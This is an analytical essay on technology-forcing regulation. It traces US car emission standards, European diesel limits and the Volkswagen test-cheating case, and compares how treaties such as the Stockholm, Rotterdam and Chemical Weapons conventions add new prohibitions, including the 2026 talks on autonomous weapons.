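The 2028 production cut-off will allow a better test. If manufacturers modify or drop failing models but keep building similar ones that pass, the limit will probably have changed what they build. If the failing models were losing customers anyway, or if governments exempt them, the limit will have changed very little.

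## Vehicle emission standards set ahead of available technology

Unlike ICAO, the US Congress chose to force technology in 1970, when it set limits on car exhaust gases that no car on sale could meet. It gave manufacturers about five years to comply and left them to work out how. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) counts a limit as technology-forcing only if engineers have already shown, at least in experiments or pilot projects, that it is feasible.

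### A 90 per cent cut in five years

American regulators at first required only what existing technology could achieve. In the 1950s, lawyers for Los Angeles County advised that it could not require emission controls until a satisfactory device was on the market, which gave carmakers little reason to sell one. A 1965 federal law also tied limits to existing technology. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay the development of emission controls.

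Congress changed its approach in the Clean Air Act amendments of December 1970, which required new cars of the 1975 model year to emit 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) than the 1970 limits allowed. The hydrocarbon limit fell from 4.1 to 0.41 grams per mile. A similar cut in nitrogen oxides was due a year later. Senator Edmund Muskie, the chief sponsor, said the law should protect health even if industries had to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time".

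Lee Iacocca of Ford warned of irreparable damage to the American economy, and a General Motors vice president told senators that health did not require such strict limits. *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004) found that the companies objected more to the cost than to the technical difficulty. But some engineers supported the law. According to Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*, Phil Myers, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, argued that government had to shape the market because individual buyers would not pay more for a cleaner car.

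### The court and the one-year suspension

The law let manufacturers apply for a single one-year suspension if they had tried in good faith and the technology was not available. Five companies applied in 1972. William Ruckelshaus, head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), refused them all.

He had little evidence. Only one of 500 test cars had met both limits, and none had been driven the 50,000 miles over which the law required cars to comply. The EPA therefore projected later emissions from readings at 4,000 miles, allowing for wear and for differences between prototypes and production cars.

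Four of the companies sued. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (February 1973), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that the EPA could take into account technology that would probably be ready in time. But the court sent the decision back because the agency had not shown that its predictions were reliable.

The judges also considered which mistake would be worse. An EPA official had argued that if the agency wrongly insisted on the strict limit, it could relax it later, but it probably could not withdraw a suspension once companies had relied on it. The judges replied that a late relaxation would probably set the limit at whatever the slowest large manufacturer could achieve. Ford, which seemed to be ahead of General Motors at the time, would then have spent money on cars that cost more and drove worse than the relaxed limit made necessary. A company that expected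 this would have reason to avoid being the first to meet the strict limit.

The judges did not believe the government would ever shut down an industry that supported about one in seven American jobs. They argued that a limited exemption could make a strict rule stronger, because officials could then enforce it firmly without causing a disaster.

Ruckelshaus granted the suspension in April 1973 but imposed interim limits about half as high as those for 1974. His reasons appear in the U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973). Manufacturers had warned that production might break down if they had to fit catalytic converters to every model at once. He therefore set stricter limits for California, which already had authority to make its own rules, so that manufacturers would have to use converters there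 first. Californians bought about a tenth of new American cars, enough for manufacturers to gain experience without risking their whole output.

### When cars met the original targets

A catalytic converter passes exhaust over metals such as platinum, which help turn hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide into water and carbon dioxide. According to the National Research Council, 81 per cent of all new cars had one in the 1975 model year, although Ruckelshaus had expected most models outside California to meet the interim limits without one. Earlier controls had altered combustion, which made cars less pleasant to drive and wasted fuel. A converter cleaned the exhaust after combustion, so engineers could restore some of the lost driveability and fuel economy. Lead in petrol ruined the catalyst, so the switch to converters also depended on the sale of unleaded petrol.

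| Pollutant | 1974 limit, grams per mile | Target in the 1970 law | Original model year | Model year in which the target applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 3.0 | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 28 | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 3.1 | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994 |

Further suspensions and a new timetable from Congress in 1977 caused the delays in the table. Congress also loosened the nitrogen oxide limit to 1.0 gram, and the EPA exempted about a third of 1981 and 1982 petrol cars from the full carbon monoxide limit. To meet the 1981 limits, most manufacturers adopted three-way catalysts, which also remove nitrogen oxides. These catalysts need a sensor and a computer to keep the mixture of air and fuel almost exactly balanced.

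The deadlines Congress set were missed, but the hydrocarbon limit still fell by 90 per cent in ten years. Limits then barely changed until 1994, and patenting of emission controls declined in the 1980s. A strict first limit may therefore also hold conduct at that level once industry reaches it. Tightening resumed after Congress amended the law again in 1990. Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues calculate in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* that air pollution per mile from new American vehicles has fallen by more than 99 per cent since standards began in 1967.

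### Whether the rule caused the technology

The idea of the catalytic converter came before the law. The engineer Eugene Houdry had designed converters for vehicle exhausts by the 1950s, and the EPA based its predictions on existing types. The remaining question is why companies turned an experimental device into one that worked for 50,000 miles and fitted it to millions of cars.

In *Innovation and Technology Policy*, Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007) counted 2,108 successful patent applications for emission controls between 1968 and 1998. Patenting rose in the 1970s and 1990s, when limits were tightening, and fell in the 1980s. In *Forcing technological change*, Lee, Veloso and colleagues (2010) combined patents with interviews and engineering conference papers. They concluded that the strict standards were important in forcing innovation, and that component suppliers did much of it in the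 1970s before carmakers took the lead.

Patent counts are a rough measure, because many inventions are never patented and many patents are worthless. But the case for a causal effect is stronger here than for aircraft fuel burn. Unlike an airline buying a more efficient plane, the buyer of a clean car pays for equipment that mostly benefits other people, so few customers would have bought a catalytic converter without regulation.

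More patents do not always lead carmakers to install a device, as the history of airbags shows. In 1970 federal safety regulators ordered the same companies to install automatic crash protection by 1973, with airbags in mind. According to Lee and colleagues, safety patents followed much the same pattern as emission patents. But General Motors sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976 and then stopped offering them. Airbags became common only after carmakers began fitting them again in the late 1980s, largely because customers had become willing to pay for safety.

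The economists David Gerard and Lester Lave attribute the different outcomes to the regulators' powers. The safety agency could postpone its own rule, so companies had reason to keep lobbying it. The EPA could grant only a short suspension, and anything more required an act of Congress. Lee and colleagues object that this explanation treats the two technologies as equally ready, though developing them may have posed different problems for carmakers and suppliers. Two cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

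Doubts about enforcement may also explain differences between companies. Chrysler spent 10 to 16 per cent as much on emission research as General Motors and Ford. According to Hudson's *Regulator credibility*, Gerard and Lave (2005) suggest in *Implementing technology-forcing policies* that Chrysler may not have believed regulators would enforce the law. The company was also smaller and had less money to invest.

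### Diesel limits in Europe

European governments mostly avoided the risk of requiring unproven technology. The National Research Council notes that they required new emission controls only after these had succeeded in the American market. Euro 1, the first in the current series of European standards, made catalytic converters normal on new petrol cars in the early 1990s, more than 15 years after most new American cars had them.

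A three-way catalyst cannot remove nitrogen oxides from a diesel car's exhaust, because a diesel engine runs with more air than it needs to burn its fuel. Manufacturers can instead recirculate exhaust gas to cool the combustion, or treat the exhaust, for example by injecting a urea solution. These methods have drawbacks, including wear, extra equipment and a urea tank that drivers must refill.

The table gives the laboratory limits for diesel cars and rounded averages from measurements on the road. Individual cars varied widely.

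| Standard | Applied to new types from | Limit on nitrogen oxides, grams per kilometre | Typical emissions on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 1 | 1992 | 0.97, including hydrocarbons | No comparable figure |
| Euro 2 | 1996 | 0.70, including hydrocarbons (0.90 at first for direct injection) | No comparable figure |
| Euro 3 | 2000 | 0.50 | About 1.0 |
| Euro 4 | 2005 | 0.25 | About 0.8 |
| Euro 5 | 2009 | 0.18 | About 0.8 |
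| Euro 6, before road tests | 2014 | 0.08 | About 0.6 |

From Euro 3 to Euro 6, the limit fell by 84 per cent but emissions on the road fell by only about 40 per cent, so a typical car went from emitting twice the limit to more than seven times it. Judged by its legal text alone, the policy would look like one of the steepest tightenings of any limit on technology.

Much of the gap came from the test, in which a car spent about 20 minutes on rollers in a warm laboratory and took 26 seconds to reach 50 kilometres per hour. Manufacturers knew the routine in advance, so they could tune an engine to run cleanly under those conditions and less cleanly elsewhere. European law prohibited defeat devices, which weaken emission controls in normal use, except to protect the engine. Some manufacturers interpreted this exception broadly and recirculated less exhaust gas in cool weather.

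Volkswagen went further and installed software that recognised the test and switched the emission controls fully on only while it was running. In 2014 engineers at West Virginia University reported that two Volkswagen diesels driven on the road emitted 5 to 35 times the American limit. The company admitted the deception in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. Volkswagen later agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American civil and criminal penalties.

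### Cheating, delay and the conditions for success

Critics of technology forcing can use both histories to argue that if a limit is too demanding, companies will lobby for delay where regulators can measure emissions properly and cheat where regulators can't. Volkswagen wanted to sell small diesels in America without the cost and inconvenience of better emission controls, and the limit gave it a reason to cheat.

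But a third diesel in the West Virginia tests, a BMW, met the American limit in most driving. This shows that engineers had a workable method, though not that a cheap car could have met the limit, since the BMW was large and expensive and had urea injection. The limit gave carmakers a reason to cheat, which the weak test made easy to do.

Since September 2017, the European Union has required new types of car to pass an emissions test on public roads, using portable instruments, as well as in the laboratory. Regulators first allowed diesels to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, or 0.168 grams per kilometre, and reduced this to 1.43 times, or 0.114 grams, for new types in 2020. Although both road limits were higher than the laboratory limit, the road test made the standard much stricter in practice. A car that just met the first road limit in everyday driving would emit 72 per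 cent less than the typical early Euro 6 diesel. Roadside measurements later confirmed a large improvement, although emissions could still rise in conditions outside the test.

Technology forcing therefore depends on measuring what cars emit in use, and on having a method that engineers have reason to think will work. In 1973 manufacturers had several such methods. Most of the industry was developing catalysts, but Honda and Toyo Kogyo, the maker of Mazda cars, planned to sell engines that did not need them. The law limited emissions without specifying equipment, so both approaches could compete.

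Companies also need time to turn a prototype into a product. American manufacturers needed about two years just to prepare their factories for a new model, so they would have had to rely more on existing designs than on new engineering to meet a strict limit announced a year ahead.

The penalty has to be large enough to deter companies but small enough for a government to impose. The 1970 law allowed a fine of up to $10,000 per car, more than most cars cost at the time. A company selling a million cars could have been fined up to $10 billion, in effect the shutdown the judges thought no government would order. A fine somewhat above the cost of compliance might have been more believable. Puller (2006) analyses the underlying problem in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*. If a regulator cannot commit to a standard, companies choose how much to innovate partly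 to influence the standard they will face.

A safety valve makes this problem worse if companies can use it repeatedly. The first American suspension lasted one year and included interim limits that still required progress. But carmakers obtained further delays, and by 1975 President Ford wanted to freeze the existing limits until 1981, according to a statement held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. As a result, companies that had invested early benefited less from doing so.

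### Euro 7

The European Commission (2022) proposed the next standard in November 2022. The rules would have started in July 2025 and required diesel cars to meet the limit of 0.06 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre that already applied to petrol cars. This was a modest step after a series of large ones, and the technology for it existed.

Carmakers objected to the cost. A study for ACEA, their trade association, put the direct cost at about €1,862 per car or van with a combustion engine, while the Commission estimated €180 to €450, according to 24 Chasa's *Новите коли поскъпват още*. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in the American debates, where industry tended to overestimate compliance costs and regulators to underestimate them, with industry making the larger errors. Several governments also argued that manufacturers should spend their money on electric cars. A draft from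 the EU Council, which Table.Media (2023) published, replaced the 2025 start with a delay of 30 months.

The law that the European Parliament and Council adopted in April 2024 keeps the Euro 6 limits on exhaust gases for cars and vans, so the diesel limit for nitrogen oxides remains at 0.08 grams per kilometre, where it has been since 2014. The International Platinum Group Metals Association, whose members supply metals for catalysts, complained in *euro 7* (IPA News) that companies would have no incentive to bring available cleaner technology to market. The association has a commercial interest, but its complaint accurately describes a standard that follows technology.

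Other parts of the law are stricter. Regulators now count exhaust particles as small as 10 nanometres, down from 23, according to Webtekno's *Elektrikli Otomobillere Yeni Zorunluluk*. IGARR's *EU* (2025) reports that the implementing rules also include road testing and protection against tampering. For lorries and buses, the law lowers the exhaust limits themselves.

Euro 7 has applied to new types of car and van since 29 November 2026 and will apply to all new cars and vans a year later, according to Libnanews' *Euro 7*. Lorries and buses follow from May 2028. The law also limits particles from brakes for the first time, to 3 milligrams per kilometre for electric cars and 7 for most others. Realitatea Financiară's *Norma Euro 7 intră în vigoare* reports that the limit will be 3 milligrams for every kind of engine from 2035. Manufacturers therefore have about eight years to cut brake particles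 from petrol and diesel cars to the level already required of electric ones, which brake partly with their motors.

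## Why some treaties added prohibitions after entry into force and others did not

Regulators tightened vehicle standards mostly by changing a numerical limit. Governments can also make a treaty stricter by extending it to, for example, another pesticide, nerve agent or weapon. The parties to the Stockholm Convention on toxic chemicals have added bans at nine meetings in a row. The parties to the Rotterdam Convention now meet in the same place during the same fortnight, but since 2006 they have failed to list the most widely used form of asbestos.

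The table compares the rules for adding an item. The years are those in which governments adopted each treaty or opened it for signature.

| Treaty | Who proposes an item | Who assesses it | Agreement needed | A party that stays silent | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants, 2001 | Any party | Committee of experts | Consensus, or three-quarters of votes as a last resort | Is bound after a year, unless it has reserved the right to opt in | List grew from 12 chemicals to 37 |
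| Rotterdam Convention on trade in hazardous chemicals, 1998 | Usually two countries in different regions, by reporting their own bans | Committee of experts | Consensus | Is bound on a set date | List grew from 27 chemicals to more than 50, without chrysotile asbestos |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 (lists of chemicals) | Any party | Director-General and Executive Council | No objection within 90 days, otherwise a conference decision | Counts as agreeing, and is bound | Novichok agents added in 2019 |
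| Main shipping treaties, 1973 and 1974 (technical rules) | Any party | Technical committees | Two-thirds of votes | Counts as accepting, and is bound | Frequent tightening |
| London Protocol on dumping at sea, 1996 (list of permitted wastes) | Any party | Scientific groups | Two-thirds of votes | Is bound after 100 days | One waste added, one removed |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Any party | No standing expert body | Consensus in practice | Is not bound until it accepts | No binding system of verification |
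| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, 1980 | Any party | Group of government experts | Consensus | Is not bound until it accepts | Blinding lasers banned in 1995, no rules yet on autonomous weapons |

### How the Stockholm list grew

Persistent organic pollutants are chemicals that last for years, travel long distances and build up in living things. The first 12 listed under the Stockholm Convention were eight pesticides, two industrial chemicals and two kinds of by-product, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 September* (2025). Countries had already stopped using most of them, so the first list required little beyond cleaning up old stocks. The parties added 19 chemicals or groups of chemicals between 2009 and 2022, three in 2023 and three in 2025. The UK government's *Amendments to the Annexes of the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants*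 (2024) records changes at each of the seven regular meetings from 2009 to 2022.

Any party can propose a chemical. The review committee first checks whether it persists, accumulates and travels far enough to qualify. It then writes a risk profile, and finally considers the costs of control and the available substitutes. Medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, which manufacturers use to make plastics flexible, passed the first check in January 2022. The committee adopted the risk profile that September and recommended a ban in October 2023, and the parties agreed to one in May 2025, according to the UK government's *Persistent organic pollutants POPs policy information*. The review of a related group of chemicals took ten years.

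The parties try to reach consensus on the committee's recommendation. If they can't, a three-quarters majority of those voting can adopt it, as the Stockholm Convention's *Amendments* describes. They first used this rule in 2015, when India opposed a ban on the wood preservative pentachlorophenol and lost the vote 94 to 2.

A country that loses a vote on a new listing can still decline to be bound by it. Under the treaty text hosted by the University of Oregon, a new listing binds every party after one year except those that have given notice that they do not accept it. A country can also declare when it joins that no addition will bind it until it ratifies that addition. China and India both did this, so the ban India opposed did not apply to it automatically. The treaty has therefore tightened less for some members than the growing list suggests.

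Exemptions weaken the list further. The parties agreed in 2025 to eliminate chlorpyrifos, a pesticide that can harm children's developing brains. But the number of exempted uses rose from 7 to 22 during the negotiations, according to Down To Earth's *Countries list hazardous chlorpyrifos for elimination with 22 exemptions under Stockholm Convention*. Delegates requested many of these at the meeting, after the review committee had considered which uses needed more time. The ban on chlorinated paraffins also came with exemptions, including one until 2041 for ammunition paint.

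The parties have also loosened a ban after adopting it. In 2023 they banned UV-328, which protects plastics from sunlight, after the airline industry assured the review committee that it was moving to alternatives. The chemical was later found in sealing tape and adhesives on nearly 4,000 aircraft. Each aircraft contained only 8 or 9 grams. In 2025 the parties granted an exemption but insisted that it should not set a precedent, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) describes.

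### Asbestos and the Rotterdam veto

When the parties to the Rotterdam Convention list a chemical, each importing country decides whether to accept shipments, and exporting countries must ensure that their companies respect the decision. The convention itself does not ban anything. This procedure, called prior informed consent, mainly helps countries that cannot easily assess chemicals for themselves.

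Chrysotile, or white asbestos, causes cancer and is still common in roofing and pipes in poorer countries. The parties to the Rotterdam Convention accepted in 2006 that it met every criterion for listing, but a few of them refused to list it. Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam objected in 2011 (Insurance Journal, 2011). Another handful of countries blocked the listing at the eighth meeting, in 2017 (Chemistry World, *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention's list of hazardous substances*). The objectors in 2023 were Russia, Kazakhstan, Zimbabwe, India, Kyrgyzstan and Pakistan, according to *UN Convention Defiled*, by the campaigner Kazan-Allen. Six parties objected again in 2025.

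Canada has since closed its asbestos mines and banned the material, yet the deadlock continued because other parties still objected. A consensus rule makes such deadlock likely in a treaty with many parties. If each of the Rotterdam Convention's 167 parties had a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, independently of the others, there would be only a 19 per cent chance that none objected. Under a three-quarters rule, with every party voting, 42 would have to object to block the proposal.

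Even so, the treaty's list has grown under the consensus rule, from 39 chemicals in 2006 to 56 in 2025 by Earth Negotiations Bulletin's count. In May 2025, after about ten years of delay, the parties added the pesticides carbosulfan and fenthion, the latter only in a concentrated form. The meeting failed to add eight other chemicals, according to an EU account published by the Austrian Parliament. Countries that used carbosulfan and fenthion had previously blocked them, whereas most of the remaining objections come from countries that produce the chemicals. The veto has thus mainly protected products that still earn money for a participating country. By May 2025, six meetings had failed to list one formulation of paraquat, a highly poisonous weedkiller, according to Down To Earth's *Rotterdam Convention deadlocked on chlorpyrifos*.

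Several governments have tried to change the rule. A 2017 proposal would have allowed three-quarters of the parties to list a chemical, but countries that supported the asbestos trade blocked it, according to the magazine Hazards. A 2023 proposal would have put the blocked chemicals on a separate list that applied only to countries that ratified it. Because this would have amended the treaty itself, three-quarters of those voting could adopt it under the rule set out in the Rotterdam Convention's *Amendments*, but it narrowly missed that majority. In 2025 Kazakhstan proposed closing any agenda item left undecided at three ordinary meetings, which would have ended discussion of chrysotile, but it withdrew the proposal.

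### Whether voting rules explain the difference

The Stockholm and Rotterdam conventions come close to a controlled comparison. They have largely the same members, share a secretariat and hold joint meetings. Their expert committees also follow the same voting rule, which lets two-thirds of the experts make a recommendation if they cannot reach consensus. The treaties differ at the final stage, when governments decide whether to accept the recommendation.

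The parties to the Stockholm and Rotterdam Conventions considered chlorpyrifos at the same meeting in Geneva. On 4 May 2025 the Stockholm parties agreed to eliminate it. Four days later, the Rotterdam parties could not agree even to share information when companies exported it, because Russia objected. Since the chemical, the scientific evidence and most of the delegations were the same, Rotterdam's veto is an obvious explanation for the different outcomes.

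But several other things differed. The Stockholm listing included exemptions that met many countries' objections, and a country could stay outside it, whereas a Rotterdam listing binds all parties. The Rotterdam decision on carbosulfan, for example, made the listing effective for all parties on 22 October 2025. Rotterdam also has no fund comparable to the one that helps developing countries carry out the Stockholm Convention. And some parties considered a second listing unnecessary once another treaty controlled the chemical. They made similar arguments against listing mercury and methyl bromide, which the Minamata Convention and the Montreal Protocol already cover.

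The obligations also differ, but this makes Rotterdam's deadlocks harder to explain, because a rule about information ought to meet less resistance than a ban. Objecting countries say that a listing works like a ban in practice. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization treats listed pesticides as highly hazardous, and Argentina says that private certifiers then exclude its farmers from markets. Observers at the 2025 meeting answered that the main certifiers had already classed the blocked chemicals as hazardous. If the observers are right, a listing does the objectors little harm, but a veto has so few consequences for them that even a small risk to trade may be enough to make them use it.

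Comparing decisions within the same treaty removes some of these differences. The parties to both conventions argued for years about setting up committees to deal with countries that broke the rules. In Rotterdam, supporters wrote the committee into a new annex, which they could put to a vote, and they won in 2019 despite a handful of objections. Stockholm's parties never agreed on a general voting rule for matters of substance, according to a factsheet from SPREP, a Pacific environmental organisation. They set up a committee by consensus in 2023, after the matter had been on their agenda for 18 years, since their first meeting in 2005. So Rotterdam, whose list was deadlocked, acted sooner by vote than Stockholm, whose list was growing, did by consensus.

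This is good evidence that voting rules matter, but governments chose those rules themselves. The negotiators of the Rotterdam Convention allowed amendments by a three-quarters vote but required consensus to add chemicals to its list. They presumably expected to disagree about chemicals that some of their countries sold. If they had insisted on voting for additions, some exporting countries might never have joined. The consensus rule may therefore explain why six countries can stop a listing, but not why the treaty contains that rule or why those six object.

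Stockholm's parties rarely vote, but the possibility of a vote probably affects how they bargain. A country that can be outvoted has reason to drop its opposition in return for an exemption, whereas a country with a veto can simply refuse. If this is right, a voting rule can bring more prohibitions while making each one less complete, as the 22 exemptions for chlorpyrifos suggest. The Montreal parties also prefer consensus but can adopt adjustments by a similar majority.

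### Counting silence as consent

Many governments fail to ratify amendments that no minister opposes, because more urgent legislation can take priority for years. This held up amendments to the 1960 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). Two-thirds of the parties had to formally accept each amendment before it could take effect. Governments adopted several sets of amendments in the 1960s and early 1970s, but too few ratified them.

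The 1974 version introduced tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough parties object. A committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency, adopts a technical amendment by a two-thirds majority. Parties then normally have two years to object, though the committee can shorten this to one. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for every party that did not object.

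Suppose a treaty has 150 parties, of which 85 support an amendment, 5 oppose it and 60 do nothing. If two-thirds had to ratify it, the amendment would need 100 ratifications and would fall 15 short. Under tacit acceptance, which counts silence as consent, it would pass, because blocking it would take 51 objections and only 5 parties oppose it.

The shipping record isolates the effect of procedure better than a comparison of different treaties does. Governments at the IMO had already approved the SOLAS amendments that never took effect, so disagreement about their content can't be the main reason they failed. After the procedure changed, amendments took effect regularly. MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, has a similar procedure. In 2008 its parties agreed to cut the general limit on sulphur in ships' fuel from 4.5 per cent to 3.5 per cent in 2012 and 0.5 per cent in 2020, and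 the rules took effect without a new round of ratifications.

Tacit acceptance helps much less against active opposition, because a majority must still adopt the change. In October 2025 IMO members voted 57 to 49 to postpone by a year their decision on rules that would put a price on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. The United States had campaigned hard against these rules, whereas the sulphur rules had faced no comparable campaign.

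The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further, in that a change itself can be approved if no party objects. The convention bans any use of toxic chemicals as weapons, whether or not they appear on its schedules, the lists that determine which chemicals countries must declare and open to inspection. Any party can propose a technical change to the schedules, which the organisation's Director-General evaluates and its 41-member Executive Council considers. If the Council recommends the change and no party objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If any party objects, the full conference decides, by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. An approved change binds every party 180 days after the official notice.

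In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. That October, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two groups of these agents to the strictest schedule of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia, which denied Britain's accusation that it was responsible for the attack, made its own proposal. The treaty's Executive Council recommended the first proposal in January 2019, but an objection meant that the conference of member states had to decide. In November, the conference adopted the first proposal and a revised version of Russia's, both by consensus, and the changes took effect in June 2020. These were the first chemicals added to the schedules since the treaty entered into force in 1997.

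Novichoks were already illegal as weapons, so the 2019 decisions extended monitoring more than the prohibition. The threat of a vote may have encouraged a compromise, since Russia could not have stopped the first proposal alone. But the attack had also made it embarrassing for any country to argue against listing Novichoks, and both sides gained something from the package. A single episode can't show how much the procedure contributed to the agreement.

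### A list of what is permitted

The treaties on dumping waste at sea changed what happens when governments cannot reach a decision. The London Convention of 1972 banned ships from dumping certain listed materials, including mercury, persistent plastics and highly radioactive waste. Some less dangerous materials required a special permit. Everything else needed only a general permit, so a new kind of waste was normally allowed until the parties agreed to restrict it.

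The London Protocol of 1996 reversed this default. It prohibits all dumping except of materials on a short list, which originally included dredged sediment, sewage sludge, fish waste, and old ships and platforms. Dumping these materials still requires a permit. Anyone who wants to dump something else must first persuade the parties to add it to the list.

Suppose ten new kinds of waste appear over a decade, and governments agree on only three of them. The other seven stay legal if the treaty lists banned wastes, but illegal if it lists permitted ones. With a list of permitted wastes, deadlock therefore leaves the prohibition in place, and those who want permission must gather evidence and allies.

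The protocol's parties have both added to the list and removed from it. In 2006 they allowed the storage of carbon dioxide beneath the seabed, which some governments wanted as a way of limiting climate change. In 2022 they removed sewage sludge, so dumping it became illegal. Changes to the list bind all parties after 100 days except those that declare they cannot accept them, but changes to the body of the protocol require formal acceptance by two-thirds of the parties. Ten years after a 2013 amendment to control experiments that alter the ocean to counter climate change, only a handful of parties had accepted it.

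The parties to the older convention had already agreed in 1993 to ban the dumping of industrial and radioactive waste, so the reversal should not be credited with ending most dumping. By 1996, accepting a short list of exceptions required them to give up relatively little. The reversal also required a new treaty, which fewer countries have joined than the convention. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Russia did not join. A strict default protects against future inventions, but countries that expect to want exceptions have a reason not to accept it.

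### The ban on biological weapons without verification

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids countries to develop or keep any germ or toxin for hostile purposes, so it does not need a list of banned agents. A germ that scientists create next year will be covered automatically. In this respect, the treaty's scope grows with technology, although its text has not changed since 1972.

The Biological Weapons Convention's weakness is that nobody has the routine power to check whether countries obey it. The Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after joining. From 1995 governments negotiated a protocol that would have required declarations and visits to laboratories. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose defence and commercial secrets. That December the review conference broke up when the United States proposed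 ending the negotiators' mandate.

At later meetings, the parties created a small support office and programmes of expert discussion. In 2022 they set up a working group whose subjects included compliance and verification, but decisions still required consensus. Countries are politically but not legally bound to submit annual reports, and many do not.

Consensus is only part of the explanation. Under the treaty, an amendment takes effect for the states that accept it once a majority of parties have done so. Supporters of inspections could have used this procedure or written a separate treaty. They did neither, probably because inspections seemed to offer little if they didn't cover the United States and its biotechnology industry.

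### Blinding lasers and autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. It consists of a framework and separate protocols, and each protocol binds only the countries that accept it. In 1995 the parties banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, before armed forces had used them widely. They defined the prohibited weapon narrowly so that soldiers could keep lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs, even if these might blind someone by accident. The ban shows that parties who decide by consensus can still add prohibitions when the countries that would have to give up a weapon don't value it much.

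Autonomous weapons are a harder case because several armed forces are already investing in them. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), these weapons can select and attack targets without human intervention once activated. The operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when. Governments began discussing them under the convention in 2014 and created a formal group of experts in 2016. On 4 September 2026, the group adopted a report by consensus that contained elements of a possible instrument but left its legal status open, according to a United Nations transcript (2026).

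Supporters of binding rules then prepared for the November review conference in Geneva. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower plan, with 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

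The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with a decision that was weaker than either plan and committed nobody to a binding protocol. The experts are to "elaborate" an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate".

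Russia led the opposition and delayed proceedings from the first day, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays Guardian reporting. The United States also resisted committing to binding rules, though diplomats said that its delegates, unlike Russia's, looked for a compromise. Procedural disputes even prevented the conference from reviewing how countries were carrying out the existing rules. A consensus rule can therefore give an objector influence over the whole meeting as well as a particular proposal.

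Majority voting would not have produced an effective treaty by itself. About 100 countries wanted binding rules within a relatively short time, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Even if all of them belonged to the convention, they would make up 78 per cent of its 128 parties, just over the share that Stockholm requires. They could have adopted a protocol, but Russia and the United States would not have had to join it. One likely reason for Russia to block an agreement it could ignore is that a widely accepted prohibition would damage the reputation of countries that went on using the weapons, and might discourage other countries from buying them.

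### Making the treaty elsewhere

Countries that want stricter rules can negotiate among themselves when a forum is deadlocked. In May 1996 the parties to the conventional weapons convention tightened its rules on landmines but did not ban them. That October, Canada invited willing governments to return within about a year to sign a complete ban. They negotiated the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States sought an exception for mines in Korea and more time to comply, did not get the terms it wanted, and stayed out. The resulting Mine Ban Treaty took effect in 1999.

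Norway used the same approach for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. In November 2006, the parties to the conventional weapons convention failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate about these weapons. Norway brought willing governments together three months later, and they adopted a ban in May 2008. In both cases, campaigning organisations helped shape the text, and no reluctant military power could veto it.

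In these cases, the willing countries replaced a weak rule with a prohibition that was strict from the start, rather than one that tightened gradually after adoption. The other countries stayed under the weak rule or under none. This resembles the narrow, deep route that Downs and colleagues modelled, except that many of the most important countries never joined. The United States, Russia, China and India remain outside both treaties. Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war, and several of Russia's neighbours have withdrawn from the landmine treaty.

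A strict treaty can also make it harder to agree elsewhere on a weaker rule for countries outside it. In 2011, parties to the conventional weapons convention considered a protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. The United States supported it, arguing that it would reach countries with large stockpiles that had rejected the 2008 treaty. About 50 countries objected, mainly because it would have given newer cluster munitions a kind of legal approval, and governments that had already accepted a ban used the consensus rule to block it. Critics of weak AI red lines now raise the same objection. It is unclear whether blocking the protocol was right, because nobody knows how many old munitions the larger countries would have destroyed under it, or whether it would have reduced the pressure to give up newer ones.

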